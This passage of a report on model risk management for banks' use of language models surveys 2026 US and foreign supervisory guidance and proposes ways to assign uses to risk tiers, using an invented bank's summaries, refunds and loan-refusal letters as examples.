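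Under the new boundary, the statistical model that scores the invented bank's loan applicants is covered, but the language model that drafts the reasons for a refusal is not. The refund agent is excluded because it is an agent, and if it only follows fixed rules, it probably wouldn't meet the definition of a model anyway. A language model that rated each complaint's severity from 1 to 5 would arguably produce a quantitative estimate, so it would be covered if not for the explicit exclusion.

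In practice, the systems that the guidance covers are often linked to those it excludes. American Banker describes auditors tracing data from generative AI tools through credit models and into the reserves a bank holds against bad loans. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and enters their income into a scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, and validating it properly requires checking the accuracy of its inputs. The bank therefore has to measure how often the language model misreads payslips, even though the guidance excludes the language model.

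The agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026, though the OCC has meanwhile produced something of its own.

### The OCC's guide for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, introduces a framework that helps the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's name for AI, adopted after an executive order that autumn, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as anything more advanced. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out.

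The OCC bases the strictness of controls on what could go wrong and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The invented bank's refund agent and meeting summaries differ in the same way.

Under the framework, risk classification may depend on potential consequences, "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency seems to mean how much power to decide or act the bank has handed over. The bank hands over very little of that power to a model that suggests a refund to an employee, but all of it, for that task, to a model that pays the refund itself, up to the $100 limit.

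Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank could consider when classifying a use case: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of the system's permissions, and interdependencies with other systems. The bank may classify the use case before deployment and again after any material change.

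Several of these factors are easy to overlook if a bank considers only whether an output is accurate. Permissions matter because an agent that can open any customer's account can do more damage than one that can only credit a fee, even if both have the same job. Interdependencies matter because a wrong answer about policy might go into a complaint reply, a training document and a refund decision before anyone notices. The bank may have thought such answers were harmless when it classified them as internal information for staff.

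The framework's 16 components cover matters such as permitted use, privacy, suppliers and testing. The first is close to a complete gating rule for one use case. As Morrison Foerster describe it, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, what data it may use, what actions it could take, and what should trigger human review or suspension.

The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee watching a screen while the refund agent makes 3,000 payments a month may have the authority to stop it, but she lacks the practical ability to prevent a bad payment if it appears on her screen only after it has gone through. A short delay before each payment would give her that ability but make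 refunds slower.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The framework's wording is correspondingly loose, with controls that "could" increase and classifications that "may" depend on consequences.

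It would still be odd for a bank to ignore the questions its examiner is likely to ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks the force of a rule. A bank can prepare for those questions by recording why it assigned each use case to its tier, without adopting the framework's structure.

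The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. As with Georgia's flat rule, it is unclear whether the reviewer was someone other than the person who prompted the model.

### How other regulators tier

US state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide for examiners. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A national bank and a state bank could therefore get different questions about the same chatbot.

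Most other countries have not followed the US in separating generative AI from models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can count as one. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Canada's guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and covers insurers as well as banks. It is separate from the directive that governs the Canadian government's own automated decisions.

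The Monetary Authority of Singapore has written guidelines specifically for AI and also works on AI agents. Its final guidelines, from October 2026, sort AI uses by impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on them.

| Document | Does it cover generative AI? | Main basis for tiers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SR 26-2 | No | Importance of the model, size and risk profile of the bank | In effect since April 2026; not enforceable |
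| OCC examiner framework | Yes | Consequences, transfer of agency, human oversight | In use by examiners; no expectations for banks |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Yes | Impact, complexity, reliance | Final; dates phased |
| UK SS1/23 | Yes, if the system meets the definition of a model | Materiality, complexity | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada's E-23 | Yes | A risk rating from factors such as complexity, autonomy and effect on customers | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

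In the British and Singaporean texts, a model's complexity counts towards its tier, while the OCC plays down technical sophistication. Both approaches have merit, because complexity makes errors harder to predict and explain but doesn't make a wrong refund more expensive. An institution could set the tier by the consequences of an error, then require more testing within that tier for systems whose behaviour is hard to understand.

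Counting human oversight when assigning a tier, as the OCC's framework does, can lead an institution to drop the oversight that justified the tier. For example, a use case might get a lower tier because an employee approves every output, but the rules for that tier might then allow sampling instead of approval. An institution can avoid this by assigning the tier as if nobody were checking, and only then deciding how outputs will be checked. This would also remove the incentive to name a reviewer who has no time to review.

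A financial services framework that the US Treasury issued in February 2026 tiers the institution more than the use case. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes it as one of the first two of six planned AI resources. It contains 230 control objectives, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* newsletter. A questionnaire about how far an institution has adopted AI determines which of them apply. That helps a small bank that is just starting to use AI, but a bank with only one AI system can still do serious harm if that system decides who gets a loan. Banks should therefore also check the consequences of each use.

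### Which practices work for language models

An inventory, a risk tier, a named owner, limits on use and an audit are useful for any system an institution relies on. But a language model differs from a credit-scoring model in ways that change what several of these steps involve.

A scoring model does one thing with a fixed set of inputs, but a language model can be given almost any task. For this reason, *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) treats multi-purpose systems as a new problem for banks' model risk teams. The model inventory therefore needs an entry for each use case, with the model listed as one of its details.

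Limits on use also need stronger enforcement for language models. A credit-scoring model only produces scores, but an employee can paste a customer's complaint into the assistant that answers questions about bank policy and ask for a reply. The bank approved that assistant for employees who know the business and can question its answers. A written restriction might not stop someone in a hurry. The bank could restrict which documents the assistant reads and block it from the systems that send letters, though staff could still copy its text by hand.

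Some uses will never appear in the inventory. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks can account for browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. It distinguishes telling staff not to use unapproved tools from having evidence that they don't. Banks had a similar problem with spreadsheets that staff built for themselves, but building a spreadsheet takes more effort than using one of these tools.

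Validation changes the most when a language model writes the letters that explain loan refusals. A default eventually shows that a credit model's prediction was wrong, but no later event reliably shows that a letter gave a false reason, since the applicant may go to another bank. Someone therefore has to grade a sample of letters against the decision records, and that person needs to know lending and the law more than statistics.

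Grading also gives weaker assurance than people tend to assume. If a fraction p of outputs is wrong and the grader catches every error, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 5%, so a clean sample of 300 letters is good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. That could still mean up to five false letters a month among the invented bank's 500 monthly refusals. If the grader catches only half of the errors, the same clean sample is consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters even with a perfect grader.

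Grading 300 letters at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. A bank can do that once, but suppliers keep changing their models, sometimes without the customer's involvement, and every change can introduce new errors. If a bank had 300 use cases and graded 300 outputs for each, it would need 15,000 hours after every update, or about eight years of one employee's work. Tiers make the work manageable by letting the bank repeat the full test for loan refusals, run a small automated test for complaint drafts, and rely on staff corrections for meeting summaries.

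A bank can run fewer tests if its contract fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. This only delays the problem, because suppliers retire old versions and the bank will eventually want newer, better ones. In September 2026, four US agencies proposed new guidance on managing suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November the Federal Reserve announced a longer comment period. Until that guidance is final, a bank has to negotiate these terms without knowing exactly what its supervisor will look for.

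Language models can also give different answers to the same request. A scoring model normally returns the same score for the same applicant, so a validator needs to run each test case only once. With a language model, the bank should run important cases several times, because a letter that is right on the first run may contain an invented reason on the fifth. According to Morrison Foerster, the reasons in the OCC's framework for adapting the scope, frequency and independence of model risk work include this variability and reliance on continuously updated outside models.

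The first of the two American Banker articles goes further, reporting that practitioners consider traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such tools. This seems right for a general-purpose assistant that staff can use as they like, because nobody can list everything they will ask it, but it is too pessimistic for a narrow use case. For example, a bank can test a fixed version of a model that drafts refusal letters from a standard record and measure how often it gets the reasons wrong. The bank can't apply that result to another task or to next year's model.

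Validation gives less assurance for text than for scores, so banks have to rely more on checking individual outputs. A bank can use credit scores directly because it has tested the model against years of defaults and repayments. A language model that drafts refusal letters starts with no comparable record, so a second person should keep checking every letter at least until the bank has graded enough of them to judge the error rate.

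### The case for a lighter touch and the case that there is a gap

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has made the main official case for regulatory restraint. In a July 2026 speech summarized by Orrick, she argued that lower-risk uses of AI should be supervised proportionately and that banks should build on the risk management they already have. She also said smaller banks need the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that fit their structure and business. A week earlier, she had told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, that what works for large institutions with complex uses "is not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses", according to ICBA's *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026).

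The cost of testing supports her on low-risk uses. A community bank that had to validate its meeting summaries as thoroughly as its credit scores would probably give up on the summaries or, worse, validate everything superficially. Not using AI is also risky. The American Banker article on regulatory silence points out that attackers don't wait for validation, so a bank that delays its defensive tools until they pass tests designed for loan-loss models may be less safe.

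But size alone is a poor guide to risk. A bank with $2 billion in assets can refuse loans for false reasons just as easily as one with $200 billion, and each applicant suffers the same harm. Bowman herself acknowledged that using AI directly in credit decisions raises more substantial legal problems than other uses. A small bank should apply the same gate to a high-risk use as a large bank would, and can save effort on everything else.

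Critics of the April guidance think that excluding agentic AI left the riskiest systems with the least supervision. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction. The OCC's November framework partly answers the criticism by giving examiners questions to ask about agents, but it doesn't give banks a standard to meet, and it comes from only one of the three agencies that issued SR 26-2.

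Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That is plausible, since supervisors can act against unsafe practices whatever the technology, but it is less certain how readily they will do so. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for criticising banks, which direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called for regulators to scrap such limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

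The August standards matter for language models because most early evidence of poor control is a process failure, such as a missing inventory entry or an untested update. Such a failure causes no loss on the day it happens. JPMorgan's manual spreadsheets looked like a documentation problem until the losses came. An examiner who waits for a material financial risk may intervene too late.

Some errors would never become material in that sense. If the invented bank gave false reasons in ten refusal letters a month, it would mislead ten applicants about why they could not borrow, but the effect on its finances would be negligible unless the errors led to a lawsuit or a fine. Model risk management developed mainly to protect banks from their own models, so an institution that adopts its tiers should judge materiality by the harm to the person who receives the output as well as to itself.

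## Assigning uses to risk tiers

Tiering starts with a written description of the use case, because an institution has to know what a system is for to judge whom an error would harm. Someone then scores a few factors, checks whether an override sets a minimum tier, assigns the tier, and records the reasons and the events that would reopen the decision. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to get an accurate description, especially from a project team that would prefer a lower tier.

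### Describing the use case

"An AI assistant for customer service" is too vague a description to assign to a risk tier. A usable description states the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, users and permissions, and what happens after it produces an output. For the invented bank's policy assistant, it might read: "The assistant answers branch staff's questions about fees and account rules from the current policy manual. It cannot open customer records. Staff may repeat its answers to customers." The last sentence is easy to leave out, but it shows that an error could reach a customer.

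Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a very large company classify their own AI projects under the EU AI Act, then logged how 67 more used an online questionnaire on their own. Those they watched answered more confidently when a system had a clear purpose and setting, and struggled with systems that did many things or were still in development. Several answered a question about intended use by imagining how someone might misuse the system, and often chose the wrong class as a result. The final questionnaire therefore asked about the system and its users first. The study measured confidence and difficulty more than accuracy, so it only indirectly supports asking those questions first.

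Small details can change a use's risk tier. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified 628 German AI startups under the Act, gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it works from predicted customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics. The institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest product, which makes sense for estimating a company's legal exposure. A bank should instead classify each use separately, or its 20,000 informal meeting summaries will face the gates meant for official minutes.

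### Five factors

The bank could score each use case from 1 to 4 on five factors:

| Factor | A score of 1 means | A score of 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One error wastes a few minutes | One error can cost someone a loan, a job, a legal right or their health |
| Reversibility | The bank can undo the effect the same day | Nobody can undo the effect |
| Number affected | Under 1,000 outputs a month | Over 15,000 outputs a month |
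| Reliance | Readers use the output alongside their own knowledge | The output takes effect by itself |
| Noticeability | Readers would spot most errors in ordinary work | Only a formal check would find an error |

Severity should reflect a plausible bad error, one worse than the typical error but milder than the worst imaginable. Reversibility means being able to undo the error's effect, which can be much harder than correcting the text. The bank can send a corrected refusal letter within minutes, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

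The number of people affected matters because a language model can repeat a mistake. A new model version might put the same invented reason for refusal in hundreds of letters before anyone notices. Monthly volume is a rough measure of how many people such a fault could affect.

Reliance and noticeability depend on the reader. Someone who attended a meeting can correct its summary from memory, but an employee who asks about a policy usually doesn't know the answer. The UC AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide*, written for administrative uses of AI at the University of California, counts it in a system's favour if users can easily identify false output, or if relying on that output would do little harm. The guide also gives credit for human review of the results, but at this stage a bank should score the use as if nobody were checking them.

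The Council advises users to treat a factor as a risk if they lack the information to assess it or the supplier won't disclose it. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite with unknown answers. The Council's rule is better because it gives the project's owner a reason to get the missing information.

### Adding, taking the highest score, or following a tree

Here is one way to score the bank's five uses:

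| Use case | Severity | Reversibility | Number affected | Reliance | Noticeability | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Policy answers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Complaint replies | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Refusal reasons | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Fee refunds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Suppose the bank has four tiers, with tier 4 the strictest, and assigns each use by adding its points. Totals of 5 to 8 go in tier 1, 9 to 12 in tier 2, 13 to 16 in tier 3, and 17 to 20 in tier 4. Refusal reasons total 14 and land in tier 3, alongside answers to staff about policy. The reliance score of 2 is debatable because, although the scoring system has already refused the loan, the applicant will act on what the letter tells her. Raising that score to 4 would bring the total to 16, which is still tier 3. The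 low volume of 500 letters holds the total down, although it doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant who receives a false one.

Adding the scores uses all the information and catches a use case that is moderately worrying in every respect. But it treats one point of volume as equal to one point of severity, without justification. Weights would let the bank change that, but *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) points out that weights can be as subjective as the scores. The UC AI Council warns that a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another and hide a significant risk in the total. A team one point over a boundary can also easily game the total by taking a point off whichever factor is hardest to check.

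Under a highest-factor rule, the tier equals the highest single score. This correctly puts refusal reasons in tier 4, however low their other scores are. The rule is also simple to audit, because a team that assigns a low tier must defend every score. But it puts meeting summaries in tier 4 on volume alone, and refunds because they take effect unread. Tier 4 would then hold 23,500 of the bank's 37,500 monthly outputs, which is close to the flat rule that tiers were meant to replace. The rule works better if only severity and reversibility can trigger the top tier.

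A decision tree asks questions in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the tier:

1. Could one wrong output cost someone a loan, a job, a legal right, their health or more than $1,000, or hide from them why they lost one of these? If so, tier 4.
2. Does the output go to someone outside the bank as a statement by the bank, or could one error cost more than $100? If so, tier 3.
3. Will someone who would probably notice an error read the output before anyone relies on it? If so, tier 1.
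4. Everything else goes in tier 2.

This puts refusal reasons in tier 4, complaint replies in tier 3, policy answers and refunds in tier 2, and meeting summaries in tier 1. The order of the questions replaces the weights, and anyone who disagrees with a result can point to the answer they dispute.

The tree ends in tier 2 because a use should have to qualify for tier 1. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's minimal-risk level as a residual category, which holds whatever doesn't fit the other levels. That is reasonable for a law that must avoid burdening low-risk systems such as spam filters, but inside an institution it would give any unforeseen use the lightest gate.

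The tier a decision tree assigns depends heavily on the tree's wording. If question 2 used "reach" instead of "go to", policy answers would move to tier 3, because they can reach customers second-hand. If every tier 3 output needed a five-minute review, the change would add 833 hours of work a month for the bank. This tree also doesn't account for volume, so the bank would need a separate cap on what the refund agent can pay out in a month.

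On balance, a decision tree seems best for assigning gates, with the five scores written beside it as a check. Total scores are still useful for deciding which of several hundred use cases to test first, because a one-point scoring error does little harm there.

### Why multiplied scales can mislead

Many institutions use a fourth method, the risk matrix, which is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. They often multiply the two scores and colour the cells green, yellow or red. Multiplying is a problem because the scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

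Suppose a likelihood score of 2 means that about 1% of outputs are wrong, and a score of 4 means about 10%. Suppose also that a severity score of 3 means $100 of harm, and a score of 5 means $10,000.

| Use | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected harm per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, minor errors | 4 × 3 | 12 | 10% of $100 = $10 |
| Rare, serious errors | 2 × 5 | 10 | 1% of $10,000 = $100 |

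The matrix ranks the first use as riskier although the second does ten times the harm. If the bank relabelled its five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the scores would become 16 and 32 and the ranking would reverse, even though the actual risks would be unchanged.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these faults mathematically. As Talbot (2018) summarises, matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also showed that they can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and rare hazards are severe. This pattern is very common in tiering, as with frequent, mild errors in meeting summaries and rare, severe errors in refusal letters.

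Talbot defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and focus decision-makers on the highest-priority risks. A group may well learn something by arguing about whether an error deserves a 3 or a 4, but the benefit comes from the argument rather than the score. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

A bank that has measured its error rate should multiply the actual quantities, as in the earlier formula for errors that get through. It usually hasn't measured the rate for a new use of a language model, and a guessed likelihood score of 2 can put a serious use in too low a tier. It is safer to assign tiers by the harm an error would do, and to use the measured error rate to decide how much testing and sampling the use needs.

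### Overrides, reasons and reopening

An override sets a minimum tier for a use regardless of its scores. The bank needs one for any use where the law requires a human decision or particular content, as it does for refusal reasons. A second override should base the minimum tier on what a system has permission to do. If the refund agent's login also lets it close accounts, the bank should tier it as a system that can close accounts, even if its instructions mention only refunds. A bank that adds points needs a third override that sends any use with a severity of 4 to the top tier. Overrides should only raise a tier. Anyone who wants a lower tier should have to request an exception with a named owner and an expiry date.

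The record can fit on a page. It should include a description of the use, a sentence of evidence for each score, any override, the names of the people who classified the use, and any disagreement between them. An auditor can examine evidence such as "Noticeability: 1, because attendees corrected 40 of the 50 errors we planted in a trial" more easily than "Noticeability: 1, staff are experienced".

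The record should also name the events that reopen the decision. The UC AI Council calls for reassessment when someone considers a model for a different use or different data, and at regular intervals. For a bank, the list would include:

- New permissions: the refund limit rises from $100 to $1,000, or the agent gains access to another system.
- New users: customers can now put questions to the policy assistant directly, and they can't check the manual.
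- New data: the complaints system starts reading medical letters that customers attach.
- A new model version: the system makes different mistakes, or fewer of them.

A new model version usually doesn't change how much harm an error would do, so the bank should repeat its tests but will rarely need to change the tier. It should also recheck whether staff would notice an error, because they may stop looking once errors become rare and subtle. New permissions or users can change the harm, so the bank should redo the classification before adding them.

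Sometimes people start using a system's output for a new purpose even though the system hasn't changed. For example, an auditor might start treating informal meeting summaries as the record of a decision, and nobody would file a change request. Only periodic checks with the people who use the output will catch this, perhaps once a year for tier 1 and more often for higher tiers.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an institution in the EU that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider, which are much heavier than those of a user. A bank that bought a general document assistant and began using it to assess loan applicants could take on these duties.

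### How reliably people classify

All of this assumes that two careful people would put the same use in the same tier, but the best evidence is discouraging. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to sort eight AI systems into the draft Act's four risk classes. Each person classified four systems using only its text and four with a decision tree. Half of the systems were clear cases mentioned in the draft, and half had been described as difficult in earlier literature.

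On the clear cases, accuracy was 65.6% without the tree and 71.9% with it. With so few participants, that is a difference of two answers out of 32, far too small to show that the tree helped. Even with the tree, about three in ten answers on these cases were wrong.

The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Values below 0.67 are too low to support even tentative conclusions. With the tree, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the clear cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the hard ones. People using a tree can disagree about one of its questions, such as whether the harm is "significant", instead of about the final class, and each then follows a different branch with some confidence.

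An institution's own tree could work better than this, because its questions can refer to dollars and named documents rather than the fundamental rights in the draft Act. It can also include examples. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, users opened the definitions and examples more than any other help, and 21 of the 67 people who worked alone still had trouble with particular questions. The European Commission also published draft guidelines in May 2026 with examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026). A bank could attach its own settled cases to each question and add to them after every dispute.

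Some uses are hard to classify because information is missing. The appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify 69 of the 628 startups it studied, even after manual review. Of the 559 it classified, 25% were high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk in 2021. The figures are not directly comparable because the institute counted each company's riskiest product and ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3). Still, an institution that expects only a few top-tier uses should be prepared to find more.

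### When the classifier has a reason to aim low

The participants in these studies had little to gain from a particular answer, but a department that wants to launch a system benefits from a lower tier, which means less work and an earlier start. Placing a use in a lower tier than its risk warrants is called under-classification. It needn't be dishonest, since a team that has spent six months on a system will tend to think of the system's errors as minor.

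New York City's Local Law 144 leaves this choice to the employers it would burden. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results and notify candidates. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, weighs the score more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its process.

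For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. According to the study, nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers without posted audits broke the law. These employers might use no such tool, might still be looking for an auditor, might be withholding the results, or might have decided that their tools were out of scope. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance".

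Nearly all of the posted audits also showed ratios above 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold below which US regulators start to suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may also explain the high ratios, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was poorly equipped to tell whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

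Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies were already known to have posted audits. Reviewing them could not have uncovered an employer that wrongly placed itself out of scope. The department accepted most of the recommendations but, citing limited resources, declined to create a process for finding non-compliance other than through complaints. Enforcement therefore depends on job applicants complaining about software they may not know exists.

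Some public agencies have similar freedom over their own systems. In a separate 2025 audit of four New York State agencies, the Comptroller found that agencies were largely left to regulate AI themselves, that each did so differently, and that there was no inventory of the AI they used (BABL AI, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*). In 2026, New York City still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

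These cases show which words to watch for, though not how often banks or hospitals put uses in too low a tier. A department can move a use down a tier by calling a letter a "draft" or a recommendation a "summary", without changing the software. Whoever assigns the tier should therefore ask what staff do with the output and look at a few real examples.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have a second person, who doesn't report to the project's owner, classify the use before seeing the first result. This person should come from another field, because two people with the same training may agree and both be wrong. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists on its team recognised some high-risk cases, while only the lawyer recognised others. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters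 with similar professional backgrounds sorted the Act's requirements, and the paper treats their agreement as a sign of consistency, not correctness. At half an hour each, second opinions on 300 use cases would take 150 hours, roughly one person's working month, plus time to settle disagreements.

A language model could give a second opinion for almost nothing. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five models vote on each use. The vote caught all 142 startups that the final human labels put at high risk, but it also marked 49 of the 270 low-risk ones as high-risk. This looks like a good screening tool, though the human reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, which probably inflated the agreement. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two authors classified 138 uses themselves, and a model agreed with them on 85%. Both studies used older models, and current ones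 may well do better. But a model that reads only the project team's description will be misled by whatever the description leaves out.

Audits of the lowest tier can catch those omissions, because an auditor can talk to users and look at outputs. If the bank has 200 use cases in tier 1 and 20 of them belong higher, an audit of 30 chosen at random would find three of the 20 on average, with about a 3% chance of finding none. At two hours per use case, the audit would take 60 hours. Auditors usually concentrate on the top tier, where the stakes are highest, but there they won't see uses wrongly placed in tier 1. The sample should also include tools that appear in purchase records or network logs but not in the inventory, or the bank will repeat the city's mistake of inspecting only those who came forward.

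The bank can also default to the higher tier when classifiers disagree or information is missing. The appliedAI tool broke ties in favour of the lower class, which may suit a survey but not a control. However, defaulting upwards can put low-risk uses in the higher tier. The five-model vote marked 18% of the low-risk startups as high-risk, and a bank that erred as often would spend much of its reviewers' time on harmless text. Departments would also learn that registering a tool brings months of delay, and some would stop registering their tools. To reduce these problems, the bank can place a use in the higher tier provisionally and give its owner a fixed period, say 60 days, to collect evidence for the lower one.

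### The example bank's tiers

With the decision tree and the overrides, the bank's five uses would have these tiers and gates:

| Use case | Tier | What decides the tier | Gate | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 1 | Attendees read them and would notice most errors | Direct use | Someone treats them as official minutes |
| Policy answers | 2 | The employee who asked probably can't spot an error | Citation of the current policy manual | Customers get access |
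| Fee refunds up to $100 | 2 | Payments take effect unread, but each loss is small | Citation of the fee and the policy that allows the refund, which an ordinary program checks before payment | A higher limit or new permissions |
| Complaint replies | 3 | The customer will act on what the bank tells them | Independent review of every draft | A proposal to send replies unread |
| Refusal reasons | 4 | A false reason can hide a mistaken refusal, and the law requires true ones | Citation of the decision record, independent review of every letter, and escalation if a reason has no matching entry | The model starts to recommend refusals |

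If reviewing a complaint reply takes five minutes and a refusal letter takes ten, independent review would take about 417 hours a month, compared with 3,125 under the flat rule. Employees would also spend some time opening the policies that the assistant cites.

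## Allowing use or action without prior approval

At the invented bank, colleagues use meeting summaries and the agent pays fee refunds without prior approval. Approving them all, at five minutes each, would take about 1,900 hours a month. Without approval, the bank can't stop an error before it takes effect, so it has to keep errors small, find them soon afterwards and be able to reverse them.

### When direct use is defensible

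Using an output without prior approval is defensible when errors do little harm, are easy to notice and can be reversed, and when the bank has measured the error rate on that specific task. Informal meeting summaries largely meet the first three conditions. A summary with the wrong deadline might waste an hour of a colleague's time, and anyone who attended the meeting can correct it by email.

An error can usually be reversed only for a limited time. The bank can correct the deadline on the day of the meeting, but not after someone has missed it. An error is therefore visible if someone will probably notice it while there is still time to fix it. A minor error can also become serious if nobody notices it, for instance if a project manager copies the wrong deadline into a plan that six teams follow.

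Measuring errors is the easiest condition to skip. A supplier's benchmark score is a poor guide to how accurate summaries of the bank's own meetings will be, given their jargon and bad microphones, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the recordings. Corrections from attendees also help, but they undercount errors because people often don't report small ones.

Suppose the bank finds that 2% of summaries are wrong and that each wrong one wastes ten minutes on average. The 400 wrong summaries a month would waste about 67 hours, while reviewing all 20,000 would take about 1,670 hours. Direct use is clearly better on those figures. Review would be better if even one of the 400 regularly led to a $200,000 mistake, which a ten-minute average could easily hide.

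### What replaces approval

The easiest substitute is to limit scope. The bank can block the summariser from disciplinary hearings and meetings with its lawyers, which prevents some of the worst possible errors without anyone having to read the outputs.

The bank also needs a log of each output, the model version that produced it, and who received it. If a new version starts confusing "thirteen" with "thirty", the bank can use the log to find every summary from that version and warn the people who received them. To check a summary later, the bank also needs the meeting recording. Keeping every recording creates a privacy problem, so the bank might choose meetings at random in advance and keep only those recordings for an extra month.

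Someone outside the team that runs the system should then choose and check a sample, soon enough for corrections to be useful. If the team chooses the sample itself, it will tend to pick summaries it thinks are good.

Finally, the bank needs a way to stop the system and undo what it has done. A named person should have the authority to switch it off, and the bank should write down the conditions for doing so in advance, because a team that has just found a problem can usually find a reason to continue. The bank should also rehearse the shutdown, since staff may struggle to replace the summariser if nobody has taken minutes by hand for a year.

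### What a random sample shows

As with the refusal letters, n random outputs contain no error with probability (1 − p)^n if a fraction p is wrong. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A sample of 300 summaries with no errors therefore supports an error rate below about 1%.

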